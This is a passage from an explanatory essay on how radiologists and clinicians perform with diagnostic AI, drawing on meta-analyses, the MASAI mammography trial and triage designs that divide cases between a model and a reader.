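The same threshold also gave different results in different places. In one screening group, PI-CAI-2B found about 26% more high-grade cancers than radiologists but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In another, it cut unnecessary biopsies by over 19% and found a similar number of significant cancers. So a hospital can't work out the break-even point for its own radiologists from published figures alone.

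Reader studies may also exaggerate AI's advantage over readers. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on breast imaging, reports a pooled AUC of 0.87 for AI and 0.81 for readers in reader studies of standard mammograms. When researchers compared AI with the original readings of consecutive screening patients, the two performed similarly.

### Seven studies of clinicians

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive general conditions under which a team outperforms both its members. They apply these conditions to seven clinical studies in which clinicians answered first, saw the AI's answer and then decided. The rates below come from the paper's counts.

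| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | *h* | *m* | *h*/*m* | *h*/*m* needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Bleeding risk (endoscopy) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Small-bowel lesions (endoscopy) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
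| Ulcerative colitis (endoscopy) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Colorectal lesions (endoscopy) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5% | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Spinal fractures (X-ray) | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% | 7.7 | 3.5 |

Clinicians did better with AI than without it in all seven studies, but they beat the AI in only three. Five of the seven AI systems were simulated, and no group took a second look without AI, so some of the gains could have come from looking twice.

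Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting it. The table fits at least as well with the explanation that people correct the AI often enough, but frequently in the wrong cases. Radiologists reading knee MRI scans caught 66% of the AI's errors, compared with 42% for endoscopists judging colorectal lesions. The radiologists still fell short of the AI because they overrode a fifth of its right answers.

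In the three successful studies, the clinicians were more accurate than the AI even without its help, so outperforming it isn't strong evidence that they knew when to trust it. Their gains over their own unaided accuracy are better evidence, especially the nine-point gain on spinal X-rays.

### What the meta-analyses found

The same pattern appears outside medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

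People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In an earlier experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. With its help, people's accuracy rose from 55% to 69% at spotting fake hotel reviews and from 81% to 90% at identifying birds.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, calibration allows a team to beat the model. But arithmetic explains part of the pattern. Someone who is already better than the AI needs only a small improvement to beat both the AI and their own unaided score, while someone who is worse must first improve enough to match the AI. The people judging hotel reviews in fact gained more from the AI (14 points) than the people judging birds (9 points).

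*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is an update that covers generative AI. It used AI agents to find experiments and extract results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, and probably few of the tasks resembled reading a scan. Still, better AI doesn't seem to have solved the problem by itself.

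*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found that AI assistance raised clinicians' sensitivity from 66% to 79% and their specificity from 82% to 87%, though the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant.

An experiment with lay people shows most clearly how assistance can help without calibration. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked online participants to guess people's ages from photographs. Participants were off by an average of 10.0 years unaided and 8.4 years when they saw a model's predictions, while the model alone was off by 8.5. Adding heatmaps made no significant difference, whether they came from the real model or were random blobs.

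Participants gained about as much as they would have by copying the model. But the predictions could make them less accurate when their own guess was good and the model's was bad. This assistance was useful in the first sense and harmful in the third. The neurosurgeons grading gliomas likewise matched the model without getting better at spotting its errors.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence from practice is MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

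The earlier results showed more detected cancers and less reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final outcomes for nearly 106,000 women. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one is due, or within two years of the screening.

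| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes the first row as a 12% reduction. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial shows that AI-supported reading is unlikely to be much worse on this measure, but not that it is better.

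The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant and came mainly from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity would have reached about 78% even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might have grown too slowly to cause harm, although sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

The MASAI trial is strong evidence that AI can be useful in screening. It had no group that relied on the AI alone, so it can't show whether radiologists with AI do better than the AI by itself. Its interval cancers, which were diagnosed between screenings, are some evidence of whether radiologists catch the AI's errors, because cancers that both miss often become interval cancers. But interval cancers also include cancers that grew after the screening, and the trial's outcomes don't show how often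 radiologists corrected the AI. The trial also can't separate the effect of the AI's marks from that of having two radiologists read the riskier mammograms. The benefit may come as much from how the programme divided the work as from how well radiologists judged the AI.

### Dividing cases between the model and the reader

Some designs go further and let the model handle certain cases alone. The program discussed earlier is wrong on 15% of bedside chest X-rays, which make up a fifth of the total, and 2.5% of standard ones. We assume our radiologist has the same *h* and *m* on both kinds.

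| Who decides | Accuracy | Errors caught per 1,000 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 95.0% | 0 of 50 |
| Radiologist reviews every prediction | 88.5% | 30 of 50 |
| Radiologist reviews only bedside X-rays | 95.1% | 18 of 50 |

The team is 6.6 points more accurate when the radiologist reviews only the bedside X-rays than when she reviews everything. She doesn't have to become better calibrated, because the hospital has decided for her when to trust the program. But she never sees the standard X-rays, so she can't catch any of the program's 20 errors on them.

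Screening programmes have begun to test this kind of triage. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, describes a prospective study in which AI ruled out low-risk mammograms and radiologists read only about a third of all the mammograms. The cancer detection rate rose by 15%, but nearly 15% more women had to come back for further tests.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations. AI triage could have cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected. If screening detects five cancers per 1,000 women, that is one missed cancer for every 7,400 women.

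*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that programs cleared an average of 42% of chest X-rays without a radiologist, with a pooled sensitivity of 97.8%. Radiologists' sensitivity ranges from 53.6% to 95.5%, depending on their experience and the disease.

Another design protects patients from cancers the model misses by using the model only to add to what people find. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which radiologists and other readers made their decision without seeing the AI's output. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI recommended recall, a panel of two or three senior readers looked again, with the AI's suspicious regions marked. A false negative from the AI therefore could not change a decision to recall. This design adds to the readers'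 work, and the panel still has to judge which of the AI's flags to believe.

### Train the clinicians or redesign the work?

Medical AI researchers Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol favour giving AI and radiologists separate roles. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* quotes their argument that combining the two's work can lead to both automation bias and "automation neglect", in which clinicians give AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a keynote in which Rajpurkar noted that radiologists had gained nothing on average from a model that outperformed 78% of them. He proposed that AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, receiving AI advice only when they are unsure.

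Dividing the work between clinicians and AI is attractive mainly because the results don't depend on thousands of clinicians each learning a model's weaknesses from rare errors. *AutoAnalysis* offers some support. Experiments that divided the work had better results than other experiments, relative both to people alone and to whichever of the person or the AI performed better alone. But the division of work was not assigned at random, and *AutoAnalysis* presents this finding as a hypothesis to test.

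Dividing cases between clinicians and a model still requires calibration. If the model decides which cases to keep, its stated confidence has to be accurate, and the hospital has to check that it stays accurate when the patients or scanners change. PI-CAI-2B's uneven results show why a threshold that works in one place may fail in another.

The savings can also be modest. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that using AI to replace one of the two readers of each mammogram in Norway would have a low to moderate effect on radiologists' overall workload, because each mammogram takes only 30 to 60 seconds to read. It also notes that the European Union's AI Act may require human oversight of each decision. Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* that "we're not there yet" with more general systems that could handle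 routine work by themselves.

Others would keep the clinician involved and improve her judgement. Campagner and colleagues want displays to show how reliable each prediction is, so that users can better judge which ones to override. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* describes AI as a teammate that gives calibrated estimates of uncertainty and continuous feedback. It says growing evidence shows that such teams can outperform either member alone. Some do, as the spinal X-rays show, but the average result in both meta-analyses is the opposite.

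The best argument for training clinicians in calibration is that designers can't foresee every failure. If a new scanner produces images that the model misreads with high confidence, a triage system will clear them, while a radiologist who looks at them may notice something wrong. The case for training is therefore strongest when assistance is judged by how safe it is.

Calibrated trust might not be enough. In *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026) propose that people sometimes follow wrong advice because it stops them thinking of alternatives. Two radiologists could trust a program equally, yet only the one who had already thought of a skin fold would question its mistaken diagnosis of pneumothorax. Pham and colleagues recommend that people record their own judgement and at least one alternative before they see the AI's answer, but they have not yet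 tested their explanation.

Hospitals can combine the two approaches. In the chest X-ray example, dividing the cases leaves the radiologist with those where the program is right only 85% of the time, so her *h*/*m* has to exceed 5.7 instead of 19. Training would help most on these cases, because she would see the program make an error on about one X-ray in seven.

A new trial could supply some of the missing evidence about safety. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. If AI supports the reading for half of them, five in every 1,000 have cancer and the AI misses a tenth of those cancers, readers will face about 175 of its false negatives. That would be enough to estimate *h* for missed cancers to within about seven percentage points, if the trial records the AI's prediction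 and the readers' decision for each woman.
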